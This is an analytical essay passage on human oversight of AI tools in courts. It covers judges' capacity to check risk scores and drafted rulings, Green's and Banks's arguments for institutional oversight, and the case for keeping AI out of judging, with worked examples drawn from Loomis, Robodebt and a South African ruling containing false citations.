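A reviewer has self-control if they can decide on any of the available actions and then carry it out. Exhaustion, severe lack of sleep and boredom all undermine this. A judge with 40 nearly identical draft orders to approve in one afternoon may know what to check and intend to check it, but by the thirtieth order may be reading without taking anything in.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. Investigators found that her distraction impaired her ability to react in time, and that Uber's design did too little to keep her attentive. Watching television could be a failure of self-control or of motivation, so the boundary between self-control and fitting intentions is not sharp. The difference still matters to a court, because rest breaks will not help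 a judge who does not care about errors.

A reliable tool can make self-control harder. Sterz and colleagues describe "learned carelessness", in which people stop checking after a long run of good outputs. Shifting attention elsewhere is rational while the run lasts, so it is hard to train people out of the habit.

### Fitting intentions

The reviewer must also want to reduce the risks and give suitable weight to other interests. Sterz and colleagues give the extreme example of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides high rankings for people of colour. In a court, the problem is more likely to be a judge who mainly wants to get through the caseload, or one who fears bad press if a released defendant commits a crime and finds a "high" risk score a convenient reason for detention.

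Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and issued debt notices when the two differed. Staff were supposed to review the notices. The EDPS concludes that in theory they had the power and understanding to override the system, but many processed notices without proper review because internal targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

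Intentions are probably the hardest of the four conditions for a court to supply. A court can stop rewarding judges for speed, but training won't make them care about the right things. The law offers little help, because little in Article 14 of the AI Act corresponds directly to this condition.

### Why judges look well placed

Reviewers with the formal power to override an algorithm can still find it hard to do so. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each person received. Advisers could override the category, but they had heavy workloads, insufficient training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

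No manager can lawfully tell a judge how to decide a case. Judges with secure tenure can depart from a score without fearing for their jobs, which protects both their power and their intentions. This protection is weaker where judges must win elections, as in Wisconsin. Judges also have formal authority to depart from a score. In *State v. Loomis*, the 2016 case on COMPAS scores, the Wisconsin Supreme Court confirmed that a sentencing judge may rely on parts of an assessment and reject others.

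Judges must explain their rulings, which can make them more attentive. However, Sterz and colleagues note that people who must file a report only when they override an output may avoid overriding it. RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons use to assess inmates, creates this problem because its users must justify changing a rating but not accepting one (Contini, Ontanu and Velicogna, *AI Accountability in Judicial Proceedings*, 2024). A judge's duty to give reasons avoids the problem because it covers every ruling.

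Written reasons also give an appeal court something to examine. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result in *Loomis*, wanted sentencing judges to go further and set out the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. An appeal court can then see whether the judge misunderstood a score, but it is less likely to find a wrong input that the judge never noticed, because the reasons will not mention it.

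Judges are also used to weighing expert evidence, such as a psychiatrist's report or a valuation. But at trial the lawyers can question the expert, and in American courts the judge may exclude unreliable science. Neither safeguard worked fully in *Loomis*. The court did not consider whether COMPAS would pass the test for scientific evidence, because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing.

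These advantages come from the judge's position and do not guarantee skill at finding a machine's errors. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes domain experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, from oversight experts, who have trained to detect AI failures. Most judges are only domain experts. They also want the tool's help with a decision while being responsible for policing it, a combination that Sterz and colleagues list as a source of conflict. Both roles usually give a judge reason to catch errors, because a wrong output spoils the ruling, but they conflict when checking takes up the time that the tool was meant to save. Banks, whose *Judges-in-the-loop?* describes the choices open to a reviewing judge, is more doubtful that judges make good overseers.

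Even a judge's legal expertise may be less of an advantage than it seems. *Judge AI* (2026) tested a language model on cases that human judges had decided in earlier experiments, under nearly identical conditions, and found that the model followed the law more accurately than the judges did. A judge reviewing that model's draft might therefore replace a correct reading of the law with a worse one. But the model's strict approach closely resembled that of students in the earlier experiments, and few people would want students to replace judges. Some of the judges may have had good reasons for departing from the rule.

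Some judges seem to improve on risk scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm's recommendations, apparently because they were better at picking out the relevant facts from information the tool did not use.

### Can a judge weigh a score without its reasons?

Of the four conditions, access to information faces the most serious objection of principle. In *Loomis*, the judge and the defendant saw the same COMPAS report, which listed 21 questions and answers about Loomis's record, such as how many times he had been arrested (12). They could check these answers, but not the secret formula that turned them into a score.

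The Supreme Court justices had the same difficulty. Abrahamson wrote that they repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how COMPAS works and that few answers were available. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, had offered to file a brief, but the court refused it. Abrahamson dissented from that refusal, writing that the court "needed all the help it could get."

In "Supervising Automated Decisions", a chapter in Bednarz and Zalnieriute's *Money, Power, and AI* (2023), Tatiana Cutts argues that when a tool predicts what a person will do, a court must know which facts the prediction rests on before using it, because some facts should not count at all. A human's involvement cannot make up for not knowing them. COMPAS's full assessment, for example, covers whether the defendant's parents separated and who his friends are. Cutts thinks that a court should not imprison people for things they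 had no fair chance to avoid. If such facts affect the score, a judge who merely gives it less weight still punishes the defendant a little for his parents' separation. The judge should give such a score no weight, but cannot identify it without knowing what went into it.

The best reply is that courts already rely on tests that judges do not understand, provided that somebody has measured how often the tests are wrong. Suppose that a tool labels 60% of the defendants who go on to miss court "high", and 30% of those who attend. A judge can then calculate how much the label should change an estimate:

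odds after the label = odds before × P("high" | misses court) / P("high" | attends)

If 20% of all defendants miss court, the odds that a defendant will miss court are 1 to 4 before the judge sees the label. The label doubles the odds to 1 to 2, or a probability of 33%. The judge has given the score a definite weight without knowing anything about its formula.

Cutts accepts this reasoning for some tools. TrueAllele is proprietary software that interprets samples containing several people's DNA. In *Commonwealth v. Foley*, a murder case, the defendant objected that outsiders could not validate the program because its code was secret. The appeal court rejected the objection because scientists can test whether a program is reliable without seeing its source code. Cutts agrees, because the software does not predict what the defendant will do.

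But the reply fails in several situations. One is when nobody knows the error rate for the people in question. This was true of COMPAS in Wisconsin at the time of *Loomis*, so a judge there had no dependable figures to put into the formula. Studies from elsewhere conflicted. A 2007 report for California's prison department could not recommend the tool for use on individuals. A 2010 study for the same department called it reliable, although the tool's violence scale missed the conventional standard.

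Further evidence creates another difficulty. Suppose the defendant with the "high" label has also missed two earlier hearings, and that such a history triples the odds of missing court. If the label rests on entirely separate facts, the judge can triple the odds to 3 to 2, or 60%. But if the label rests only on those missed hearings, it adds no information, and the correct figure is 43%. A judge who does not know how the score treats missed hearings cannot choose between these figures, however accurate the tool is on average. Knowing the tool's error rate also does not answer Cutts's moral objection, because a score can predict well by using facts that a court should ignore.

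The reply barely applies to draft rulings, because a text model answers a new question in each case. Its error rate in simple tenancy disputes is a poor guide to its reliability in an unusual insolvency.

Courts can obtain some of the missing information. Cutts points out that a tester can find out which facts matter, without exposing the code, by changing one input at a time and checking whether the prediction changes. A court could make such tests a condition of buying the software, and judges would then know whether a score already includes missed hearings. Courts can also choose simpler aids. Finnish judges have built their own sentencing guidelines for drunk driving, which recommend a sentence based on factors such as alcohol level and earlier offences. Judges who use them can see what each factor contributes.

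In other cases the judge does not need the tool's reasons. Contini and colleagues argue that even an inscrutable system is safe if the judge can compare its output with its input. In many Italian courts, judges dictate the minutes of a hearing to speech-to-text software while the lawyers and parties follow the text on a second screen and ask for corrections. They can do this without knowing how the software recognises words. A judge cannot check a COMPAS score in the same way, because the answers in the report do not show what the score should be. The case for relying on a well-supported judge is therefore much stronger for transcripts than for secret risk scores.

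### What would count against the view

This view may be impossible to refute with evidence, because whenever judges miss errors, a defender can say that they must have lacked sufficient knowledge or self-control. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave "sufficient" vague so that their conditions fit many settings. To test the view, a court would have to decide in advance what support it will give and then measure how well the judges perform.

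Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, suggest interpreting the results using signal detection theory, which separates two influences on how many errors people report. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Response bias is how readily they report an error, given the same evidence. The distinction matters because a judge can catch more errors simply by objecting to more outputs, right or wrong.

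With d again as the detection rate and w as the share of right outputs that judges spoil, the standard measure is:

sensitivity = z(d) − z(w)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The table uses invented figures for a tool that is wrong in 20 of every 100 cases.

| Judges | d | w | Sensitivity | Result per 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
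| Without support | 40% | 10% | 1.0 | 8 errors corrected, 8 added |
| After a warning to be sceptical | 60% | 22% | 1.0 | 12 corrected, about 18 added |
| With effective support | 60% | 10% | 1.5 | 12 corrected, 8 added |

The warning and the effective support raise the detection rate equally, but the warning only makes judges more suspicious, and their rulings get worse. The view predicts the pattern in the last row, where supported judges are more sensitive than unsupported ones and correct more outputs than they spoil. It would count against the view if support only made judges override more often, or if supported judges still added as many errors as they removed. Studies of how judges override risk scores, and of how training affects their use of generative AI, bear on parts of this prediction.

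Even effective support may not be enough when the tool is more accurate. If the tool were wrong in only 5 of every 100 cases, the judges in the last row would correct 3 errors and add between 9 and 10. Gaube and colleagues call the most demanding form of effective oversight "synergy", in which the human and the AI together perform better than either alone. A judge can meet all four of Sterz and colleagues' conditions reasonably well and still not achieve synergy with the tool.

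Courts may be tempted to skip such measurements. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and empirical tests, which take a lot of resources. A court could tick off one item for each condition (an override button, a manual, regular breaks and a code of conduct) without learning how many errors its judges catch.

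## The view that institutions must carry the oversight

Suppose a court plants errors in old files and finds that its judges miss most of them, even with time and training. The court could keep improving that support, but supporters of institutional oversight would have it rely less on individual judges. They want a body with wider knowledge and more power to review the tool and how people use it, instead of leaving each user to do so case by case.

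### Green's case against relying on the user

The most developed argument for this approach comes from Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings that describe what humans should do when a government uses an algorithm, and sorted them into three groups:

- Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Green objects that even superficial human involvement can take a decision outside such a rule.
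- Fourteen stress human discretion. Ten of these concern American risk tools in criminal justice and child welfare, and they present the freedom to override as a safeguard. Green replies that people often reject accurate advice and follow bad advice.
- Seven want human involvement to be "meaningful". They suggest that reviewers must be able to disagree with the tool, understand it and weigh all the relevant information, but none gives a standard for deciding whether a particular review qualifies.

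Green's evidence that people oversee algorithms badly comes from many fields. Police officers in London, for example, judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Green also acknowledges a contrary study, in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors.

Much of this research concerns predictions. Green argues that staff may struggle to check a tool's predictions because governments adopt such tools for predicting better than the staff do. This applies less to drafts, since a judge who could not write a better ruling than the model may still notice a wrong date in its draft.

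Green argues that if people cannot oversee these tools, a rule requiring oversight does harm because it makes a flawed tool look safe enough to use. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin court doubted the accuracy of COMPAS and worried about due process, but relied on judges' discretion to deal with both problems. The court upheld the sentence because the scores had not changed it. Green sees this as a contradiction, since scores can improve decisions only by changing some of them. The contradiction is not quite complete, because the ruling let judges use the scores for other parts of a sentence, such as the conditions of supervision.

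Human oversight can also shift blame onto the person using the system. Detroit police arrested a Black man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. All three companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the officers, because they chose to put such a system into use. In a court, the administrator who buys a tool and the company that sells it could likewise blame the judge who signed the ruling.

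Even if reviewers corrected all of a tool's mistakes, the tool could still violate people's rights when it works as intended. Green thinks correcting the mistakes could make matters worse, because critics would find it harder to argue that the government should not use the tool at all.

### Justify the tool, then ask the public

Green would require a government agency that wants to use an algorithm in important decisions to publish a written justification and win approval for it. Green does not want governments to reject all algorithms or to let them run without people.

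The first question in the justification is whether the tool should be used in the decision at all. Green would rule out some uses, including facial recognition by the police, however accurate the tool is. For other uses, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the tool is. A trustworthy tool has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness for the specific task, and its source code, training data and development are open to scrutiny. The tests must be stricter when the stakes are higher.

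| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy tool | Humans decide, with the tool's help only where research shows a benefit | Humans decide alone |
| More trustworthy tool | The tool decides, mostly or entirely | Humans decide, with the tool's help only where research shows a benefit |

COMPAS, as it stood in *Loomis*, would belong at the top right, because sentencing needs a great deal of discretion and the tool was secret and had not been tested locally. A well-tested, open risk score for pretrial release would fall at the bottom right, because a judge has to balance the prediction against other considerations. Transcription needs little discretion, so a tested tool could do most of it. Green's demand for open source code is stricter than the approach in *Commonwealth v. Foley*, where outside testing was enough.

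The agency must also show that people can oversee the tool. Green suggests starting with cheap online experiments on laypeople to find where they misuse the output and to test remedies. Practitioners, such as judges, would then use the tool in a simulated setting. The agency may adopt it only if these studies suggest that it improves decisions and that reviewers can do what the policy requires of them. After adoption, the agency must keep monitoring, for instance by recording overrides and checking them for racial disparities.

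Green's important change would be to shift the burden of proof, so that governments assume human oversight does not work until the agency shows that it does. Green notes that no existing policy required agencies to test oversight before a tool came into use. A court could run such a test with planted errors and publish the results.

In Green's view, what counts as an improvement depends on the decision. A court with a five-year backlog might reasonably define improvement as faster rulings with no more errors. It should choose its measure before it tests the AI system, or it will be tempted to pick whichever measure came out well.

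The public, or a body answerable to it, then reviews the report. Green's first model for this is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a city department that wants surveillance technology must publish a report on its uses and effects, and the city council discusses the report at an open meeting before voting. The second is the "notice-and-comment" procedure that United States federal agencies follow when they make rules. An agency announces a proposal, accepts comments and explains how the final rule responds to them. A court can later examine whether the agency took the comments seriously.

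### Why Banks thinks the task is too big for judges

Green writes about government in general, and judges might be an exception because they have more independence and legal training than most officials. Isabella Banks, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, examines this possibility in *Judges-in-the-loop?*. Banks concludes that the oversight role created by the AI Act is too big for the judges who use high-risk tools to handle alone, although they are an obvious choice for it. Banks reaches this conclusion after considering the professional responsibilities, skills, motivations and biases that judges bring to the work.

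Each of these four qualities has a weakness. A judge's responsibility is to the parties in the present case, so a judge who spots an error may correct it without warning colleagues who use the same tool. Judges are skilled at weighing evidence about one dispute, but this helps little in estimating an error rate. A conscientious judge is motivated to get the ruling right but has less reason to document a fault for the supplier. Selective adherence, a form of bias, can lead a judge to scrutinise only the outputs that seem surprising.

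A further problem is that judges may use their discretion over a tool in different ways, according to AlgoSoc's *Operationalising human oversight of AI-supported judicial decision-making*, an outline of Banks's doctoral project at a Dutch research consortium. Similar litigants could then be treated differently, and the court would lose the consistency that was one reason for using the tool. The outline adds that courts cannot easily experiment to find the best arrangement when people's liberty is at stake. Green's simulated trials would avoid part of this difficulty, because they need not involve live cases.

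At a workshop in Eindhoven in July 2025, Banks and Jacqueline Kernahan of Delft University of Technology explored why reviewers overlook unfairness. According to AlgoSoc's *Interactive workshop* (2025), participants played developers, users or people subject to a tool's decisions in case studies from health care and welfare. Every group received the same information, but each tended to assume that the others knew more and had more control. In court, a judge might likewise assume that the supplier had tested the tool for bias, while the supplier assumed that the judge would notice any that remained.

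The participants then learned what had happened in the real cases. They observed that both systems seemed to reinforce the biases of the people who were supposed to check them, because the developers had built the systems on those people's intuitions. The workshop did not study judges, but the same problem could easily arise in court. If a tool learns from past rulings that were too harsh on young men, a judge from the same court may find its output sensible, and having more time and fewer distractions while reading it will not help.

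Banks would keep judges involved in oversight but in a different way, which Banks argues would meet the AI Act's requirements and protect judicial values and fundamental rights more reliably. Banks and Kernahan also list collective and institutional oversight among the approaches they are exploring. Judges on a joint body, for example, could choose the test cases, decide which legal errors matter most and write the instructions for use. They would apply their expertise to the tool as a whole, alongside colleagues who can read the statistics.

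### A dedicated body for court tools

*From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight of judicial decision support systems* (*Media Laws*, 2026) also asks whether judges have the capacities that the AI Act expects of overseers. It argues that judges should not bear sole responsibility, because they may lack full control over the systems, and that courts should instead have dedicated oversight bodies that combine "human design" and "human review".

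In a court, human design could mean that people decide in advance what the tool may do, where to set the threshold for "high" risk, and in which cases judges should not use it. Human review would then cover the tool's outputs and how judges respond to them. There is good reason for the same body to do both, because if its reviewers find that summaries often leave out arguments about time limits, it can have the tool changed. A judge who finds the same fault can usually correct only the summary at hand.

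A body with these tasks would need a judge, a statistician, someone who can test software, a clerk who knows how files reach the judge, and a lawyer who regularly represents the people affected. It would also need the power to suspend a tool. Without that power, it could do little more than write warnings, like Ofqual's advisory group.

The article objects only to judges being *solely* responsible, so judges would keep a share of the work. A sensible division would give the body what stays the same from case to case, such as the formula, the threshold, the error rates and the supplier's updates. The judge would check the details of each case: whether the inputs are right for the defendant, which facts the tool left out and what the parties have said about it.

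### A pattern that one judge cannot see

Suppose ten judges each use an AI tool to summarise 100 files in housing disputes. A court body later has clerks compare all 1,000 summaries with the files and mark every summary that omits an argument that could have decided the case. The figures below are invented.

| Litigant | Summaries | With a serious omission | Error rate | Expected in one judge's 100 files |
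|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a lawyer | 800 | 24 | 3% | 2.4 in 80 files |
| Has no lawyer | 200 | 18 | 9% | 1.8 in 20 files |
| All | 1,000 | 42 | 4.2% | 4.2 in 100 files |

The tool fails people without a lawyer three times as often, perhaps because they describe their arguments in everyday words that the model does not recognise as legal points. A judge cannot see this pattern in a single case. Each summary reads well, and even a judge who checked every summary against its file would find only about two omissions in each group. Roughly one judge in seven would find none among litigants without a lawyer.

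A simple calculation shows how much the larger number of cases helps. The standard error measures how far a gap between two groups would typically stray from zero by chance if the tool treated both alike:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here p is the overall error rate, 4.2%, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of files in the two groups. For one judge, with 80 and 20 files, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so a gap of 6 points could easily be due to chance. For the whole court, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so the same gap is almost four times the standard error. Statisticians commonly suspect a real difference when the gap is at least twice the standard error.

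Based on this finding, the body could instruct judges to read the full file whenever a party has no lawyer. These cases make up a fifth of the files but contain 18 of the 42 omissions.

The method has limits. Clerks have to reread 1,000 files and record the characteristic that matters. If they had noted only age and sex, they might have missed the problem. A small court may also have too few files for a reliable result. With 200 files in the same proportions, the gap would be only 1.7 standard errors.

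### Brazil and the United States

Courts can get larger numbers by pooling their cases, which is easier if one body sets the rules for all of them. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) compares how the judiciaries of Brazil, China and the United States govern AI. Brazil has strong central governance, a shared commitment to digital records and, according to the paper, the highest rate of litigation in the world. Its courts build their own generative AI systems under the National Council of Justice's Resolution 615/2025. Like the AI Act, the resolution sorts uses by risk. It prohibits some, such as predicting reoffending from personality traits, and requires safeguards for those it classes as high-risk.

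The prohibitions resemble Green's category of unacceptable uses. They have an advantage over review by the judge because the court should never receive a personality-based prediction, so nobody in a remote courthouse has to notice that it is unsound.

American courts have been more cautious and more fragmented. Ferrari and colleagues trace this to early trouble with risk scores, a strong emphasis on due process and judicial autonomy, and the lack of a central authority over the courts. So American courts have fewer systems built specifically for them and more local pilots. Los Angeles evaluates its own tool, for example, and federal judges set different rules for their own staff.

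Fragmentation limits the harm from a bad tool to the county that uses it. Courts could also learn more from fifty pilots than from one national system, but only if those running the pilots measured the same errors and published the results. A central body can require common measurements, but its mistakes affect every court at once.

Ferrari is a Brazilian federal judge who served on the National Council of Justice's working group on regulating generative AI, so the favourable account of Brazil is well informed but comes from someone with a stake in its rules. The comparison covers rules and adoption, and does not establish that Brazilian rulings contain fewer AI errors than American ones.

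### Who controls what courts buy

Green would leave the final decision to the public or an elected body. This is awkward for courts because a government that chose the judges' software could influence their rulings. A South African judge recently argued that the judiciary itself should keep control.

*FJL v TGO* (2026) arose from a dispute between parents over where their children should go to school. An acting judge of the Johannesburg High Court decided the dispute, and in July 2026 three judges dismissed the appeal because the outcome was right. But the acting judge's ruling contained at least 11 fictitious or incorrect citations, according to Broughton (2026) in *South Africa*. In a separate opinion, Judge Ingrid Opperman described the errors as consistent with AI "hallucinations" and referred the matter to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers. According to City Lawyer,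 the court did not find as a fact that the acting judge had used AI, because the acting judge had not yet had a chance to respond.

Polity's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Judicial decision-making* (2026) reports that Opperman drew on international research and wanted the judiciary itself to decide how courts build, buy and use AI. Opperman believed this would keep human review and judges' own reasoning central.

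Control over procurement is valuable because a court has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. It can then refuse a secret threshold, demand access for testers and require notice of every update. A judge who receives the finished tool can do none of this. But procurement rules do not cover a public chatbot that a judge opens on a phone, so courts also need rules on use. Mawson reports that the South African judges' conference in July 2026 asked a judicial committee to finalise the draft policy on AI and called for clear rules on permitted and prohibited uses.

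The way the false citations were discovered also supports institutional checks. Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge*, a law firm's commentary on the case, notes that no court process found them. The appellant's lawyers audited the citations and took the results to the librarian. Parents who could not afford an appeal might never have learned that the citations were false. A court office could run every citation in a ruling through a database before release, which would cost little and would not interfere with the judge's reasoning.

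Judicial control and public review are partly compatible. A judicial council could publish its justification for a tool, invite comments, answer them and then decide itself whether to adopt the tool, much as American agencies do when they make rules. The public would have less power than Green wants, but could still find out what evidence the council relied on.

### When the justification becomes a formality

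Green accuses governments of using human reviewers as cover for bad tools, and a written justification could provide the same cover. The officials who want the tool would probably write the report, using figures from its vendor. Few members of the public will comment on 200 technical pages. One participant at the Eindhoven workshop said it had been much easier to describe each system's benefits than to foresee its risks, and a report by a tool's supporters is likely to have the same imbalance.

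Courts can make empty reports harder to write. Before testing a drafting tool, a court could announce that it will reject the tool if judges catch fewer than half of the planted errors or spoil more than 2% of the sound drafts. Someone who had no part in choosing the tool should run the test. Approval should lapse when the supplier replaces the underlying model, because test results for the old version may not apply to the new one.

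Under Green's rule, a court that cannot afford these precautions would have to do without the tool. That may be the right result for a secret risk score, but it is harder to defend for a summariser that could shorten a long queue, since the people waiting suffer from the delay. Green's two-stage procedure is also itself a proposal, so by Green's own standard somebody should test whether courts that follow it make better decisions than courts that do not.

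### Someone to answer for this case

Institutional oversight does not remove the need for a judge who has read enough to decide the case and explain the result. A tenant who has just lost a home, for example, wants to know whether the court considered the argument about a broken boiler. Only the judge who heard the case can answer that, because an oversight body's statistics, such as the tool's overall error rate, don't show how the court treated a particular argument.

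Dividing the work between the judge and the body that approves the tool creates a new way to avoid responsibility. The judge may say that the body approved the tool, and the body may say that the judge should have read the file. A court can reduce this risk by assigning the duties in writing. The body would be responsible for faults it knew about or should have looked for, and for passing on warnings. The judge would be responsible for the ruling, and could not cite the tool's approval as a reason to believe a particular summary.

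Litigants also need a way to find out what went wrong. Opperman's opinion raises the possibility of a case in which "the true decision maker was a machine", and Webber Wentzel considers the right to a human judge "difficult, if not impossible, to vindicate". Green similarly objects to laws that let people request human review after an automated decision, because many people lack the means or knowledge to ask and the harm has already happened. An oversight body that discovers a fault should therefore trace the affected cases itself. In the housing example, all 42 litigants would receive a letter naming the argument the summary omitted, while they still had time to appeal.

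## The view that AI should be kept out of judging

Both views discussed so far allow a judge and an AI tool to work on the same decision, and they differ mainly over who should check the tool. Supporters of a third view object to sharing the work. They would give machines whole tasks that do not need a judge, such as transcribing a hearing, and keep them out of tasks that do. They therefore oppose arrangements in which software proposes a ruling and a judge approves it.

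### Why assistance can be worse than delegation

Supporters of separation think a tool that helps a judge can be less safe than one that decides alone, because the judge's presence lowers the standard that people demand of the tool. If software decided eviction cases by itself, a legislature would have to authorise it and somebody would have to show that it was accurate enough. If a judge signs each ruling, a court can adopt the same software without a special law or demanding tests, because everyone expects the judge to catch its mistakes. A judge who then approves nearly everything the software recommends has delegated the decision in practice, and litigants do not get the safeguards that open delegation would have brought.

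Some invented figures show the effect. A court would let a tool decide alone only if at most 2 in 100 of its rulings were wrong. When the tool assists a judge, the court accepts 8 wrong drafts in 100, because it expects judges to catch three-quarters of them. With e again as the share of wrong drafts and d as the detection rate:

errors that remain = e × (1 − d)

If judges catch 75%, 2 errors in 100 remain, as planned. If they catch only 25%, 6 remain, three times what the court would have tolerated from a machine acting alone.

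The argument therefore holds only if people relax their standards when a judge is present and judges catch fewer errors than people assumed. Green's criticism of *State v. Loomis*, that judges' discretion made a doubtful tool acceptable, supports the first condition. The EU's AI Act is a partial counterexample, because human review of a tool's output does not by itself exempt the tool from the high-risk rules.

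Keeping a human in the loop is popular partly for reasons unrelated to accuracy or to how well judges catch errors in a draft. Shoppers offered three versions of a product often choose the middle one, and a judge assisted by AI looks like a sensible middle option between a judge working alone and AI deciding alone. People also like to have an identifiable person to blame, and may even accept more errors in return.

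### Fading vigilance and lost skill

People can miss a language model's errors because they tend to expect software to fail the way a person would. A clerk who cannot find a precedent usually says so, but a language model may make one up and cite it fluently. Errors are also hardest to spot in tasks that people do badly themselves, and these are often the tasks where a machine's help seems most attractive.

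Even a reviewer who knows what to look for may stop noticing it. Vigilance, defined in this research as the ability to detect unpredictable events over time, tends to decline while people monitor an automated system, and it declines faster the more capable the system appears. The effect is strongest when the system handles some of a person's tasks and the person does the rest. People in that position can look at conflicting data without taking it in.

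This resembles the day of a judge who hears witnesses in the morning and approves AI drafts in the afternoon. But the findings come from general research on automation, not from courts. Unlike a driver, a judge can also put the draft aside and reread it the next morning.

Supporters of separation argue that people who only supervise a task get worse at doing it, and that this would apply to judges too. They may be right, though the studies they rely on mostly concern pilots, drivers and doctors. Writing a judgment is one way to discover that an argument does not work, and a judge who has edited AI drafts for ten years may have lost the habit of testing arguments this way. Newly appointed judges might never acquire it. Still, landing an aircraft by hand and interpreting a contract are different skills, so evidence about pilots is a weak guide to how quickly judges would lose theirs.

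### Dividing the work instead of sharing it

The proposed remedy is to break a judge's work into tasks and give each one entirely to either the judge or the machine. Of the court tools described at the start, those for administration and transcription suit this approach best. Software can put a judge's text into the court's template, sort documents by date or answer routine questions from the parties at night. None of these tasks requires a judge's training, and a court can test the tool on each one before handing it over.

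Dividing the work in this way can add hazards even after proper tests, though supporters claim it does not. Transcription is suitable more because the people who heard the witness can correct its errors than because it is a separate task.

Some tasks cannot be divided between a judge and a model. When a model drafts a ruling and a judge revises it, nobody can tell afterwards whether the judge weighed the evidence or accepted the model's assessment of it. For such tasks, supporters want an explicit choice between having the judge do the work alone and having the law openly assign it to the machine, with standards to match. They doubt that Green's written justifications would be enough, because an agency that wants a tool can contrive a case for it. If people find human judging too slow, supporters would rather they openly change what they expect of judges than let those expectations change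 through the use of software.

A court that reserved drafting for judges would give up most of the time saving that Shenzhen reports, and people would wait longer for rulings.

### Do language models only imitate legal reasoning?

Many supporters add that judges and language models differ in kind. They argue that a model reproduces statistical patterns from earlier texts without understanding the people and events they describe. It works from many past cases towards the new one, while a judge, at least in the civil law systems of continental Europe, starts from a general rule and applies it. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein distinguished between following a rule and merely behaving in accordance with it. A child who copies the right answers to a set of sums behaves in accordance with arithmetic but does not follow its rules.

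The claim looks weaker in late 2026 than it did when ChatGPT appeared. Leading models now work through a problem in steps before they answer, and they solve problems whose answers appear in no earlier text. In the *Judge AI* experiment, the model followed the law more accurately than judges did. Models have also begun to decide real disputes. According to *SB 574* (2026), an analysis for California's legislature by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the American Arbitration Association, a private dispute resolution provider, offers an "AI Arbitrator" for construction cases, trained on more than 1,500 past decisions.

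Supporters can reply that a correct result does not prove understanding, and that the steps a model displays may not be the ones that produced its answer. Both points are fair, but nobody can inspect how a judge reached a result either. If a model applies time limits correctly more often than judges do, its lack of understanding gives a litigant little reason to prefer the judge on that question. Models compare less favourably at trial, where a judge must establish the facts by questioning witnesses instead of receiving them in writing.

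### Who may decide, and whose reasons count

Two other arguments for keeping AI out do not depend on how well models reason. The first is that a judgment binds the parties because the state appointed the person who gave it. The parties can ignore a law professor's opinion on their dispute, even if it is correct. *The fully automated court decision is an illusion*, published by the German AI law association RAILS, argues on this basis that the constitution reserves final judicial decisions for certain natural persons, whatever a machine can do.

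This argument is stronger against robot judges than against AI assistance, because a judge who signs a draft unread is still an appointed judge. Researchers at the University of Münster try to extend it to assistance. Article 92 of the German constitution entrusts judicial power to the courts, and the researchers consider this monopoly at risk when hard-to-understand AI recommendations largely shape decisions. They study predictions about offenders under the criminal code, including those that judges make before suspending a sentence or releasing a prisoner early, and ask how transparent a recommendation must be for the decision to remain the judge's. If some level of transparency is enough, the constitution does not require courts to exclude AI from these decisions.

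The second argument is about the reasons judges give for their decisions. Turbék, an independent expert on AI governance and a former diplomat, recommends that the reasoning of every decision be "the judge's own intellectual product". In this view, giving reasons is part of deciding, because it limits what a judge can decide. A judge who wants to evict a tenant but cannot write a lawful justification has to change the result. If a model can write a plausible justification for either result, the judge may never find out that the preferred result was hard to defend.

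Better models make this problem worse because they can produce more convincing reasons for a weak decision. This is a particular risk in Shenzhen, where the model writes the reasons.

### When the judge does not know what is right

In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) finds a weakness in the leading arguments on both sides. The title refers to Hercules, an ideal judge imagined by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Real judges often have normative uncertainty, or uncertainty about what one ought to do, which can remain even when they know all the facts.

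Opponents of machine judges often argue that people deserve an explanation that matches how the decision was really made, and that opaque models cannot give one. Cox replies that conscientious human judges often do not give one either. In an invented example, a judge must decide whether to accept an appeal that arrived a day late. The judge thinks it 60% likely that the law forbids exceptions and 40% likely that it requires one here. Wrongly accepting the appeal would cost the other side a few weeks, while wrongly refusing it would cost the appellant a home. If the first wrong counts as 1 and the second as 10:

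expected wrong from accepting = 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

expected wrong from refusing = 0.4 × 10 = 4

The judge sensibly accepts the appeal. But the judge will probably write in the ruling that the law requires an exception, despite thinking it probably does not. The judge means well, but the written reasons are not the ones that led to the decision.

Cox's argument weakens the demand that judges give their own reasons, if "own" means a faithful record of the judge's thinking. It weakens the point about limits less, because the judge in the example still had to find a lawful basis for accepting the appeal.

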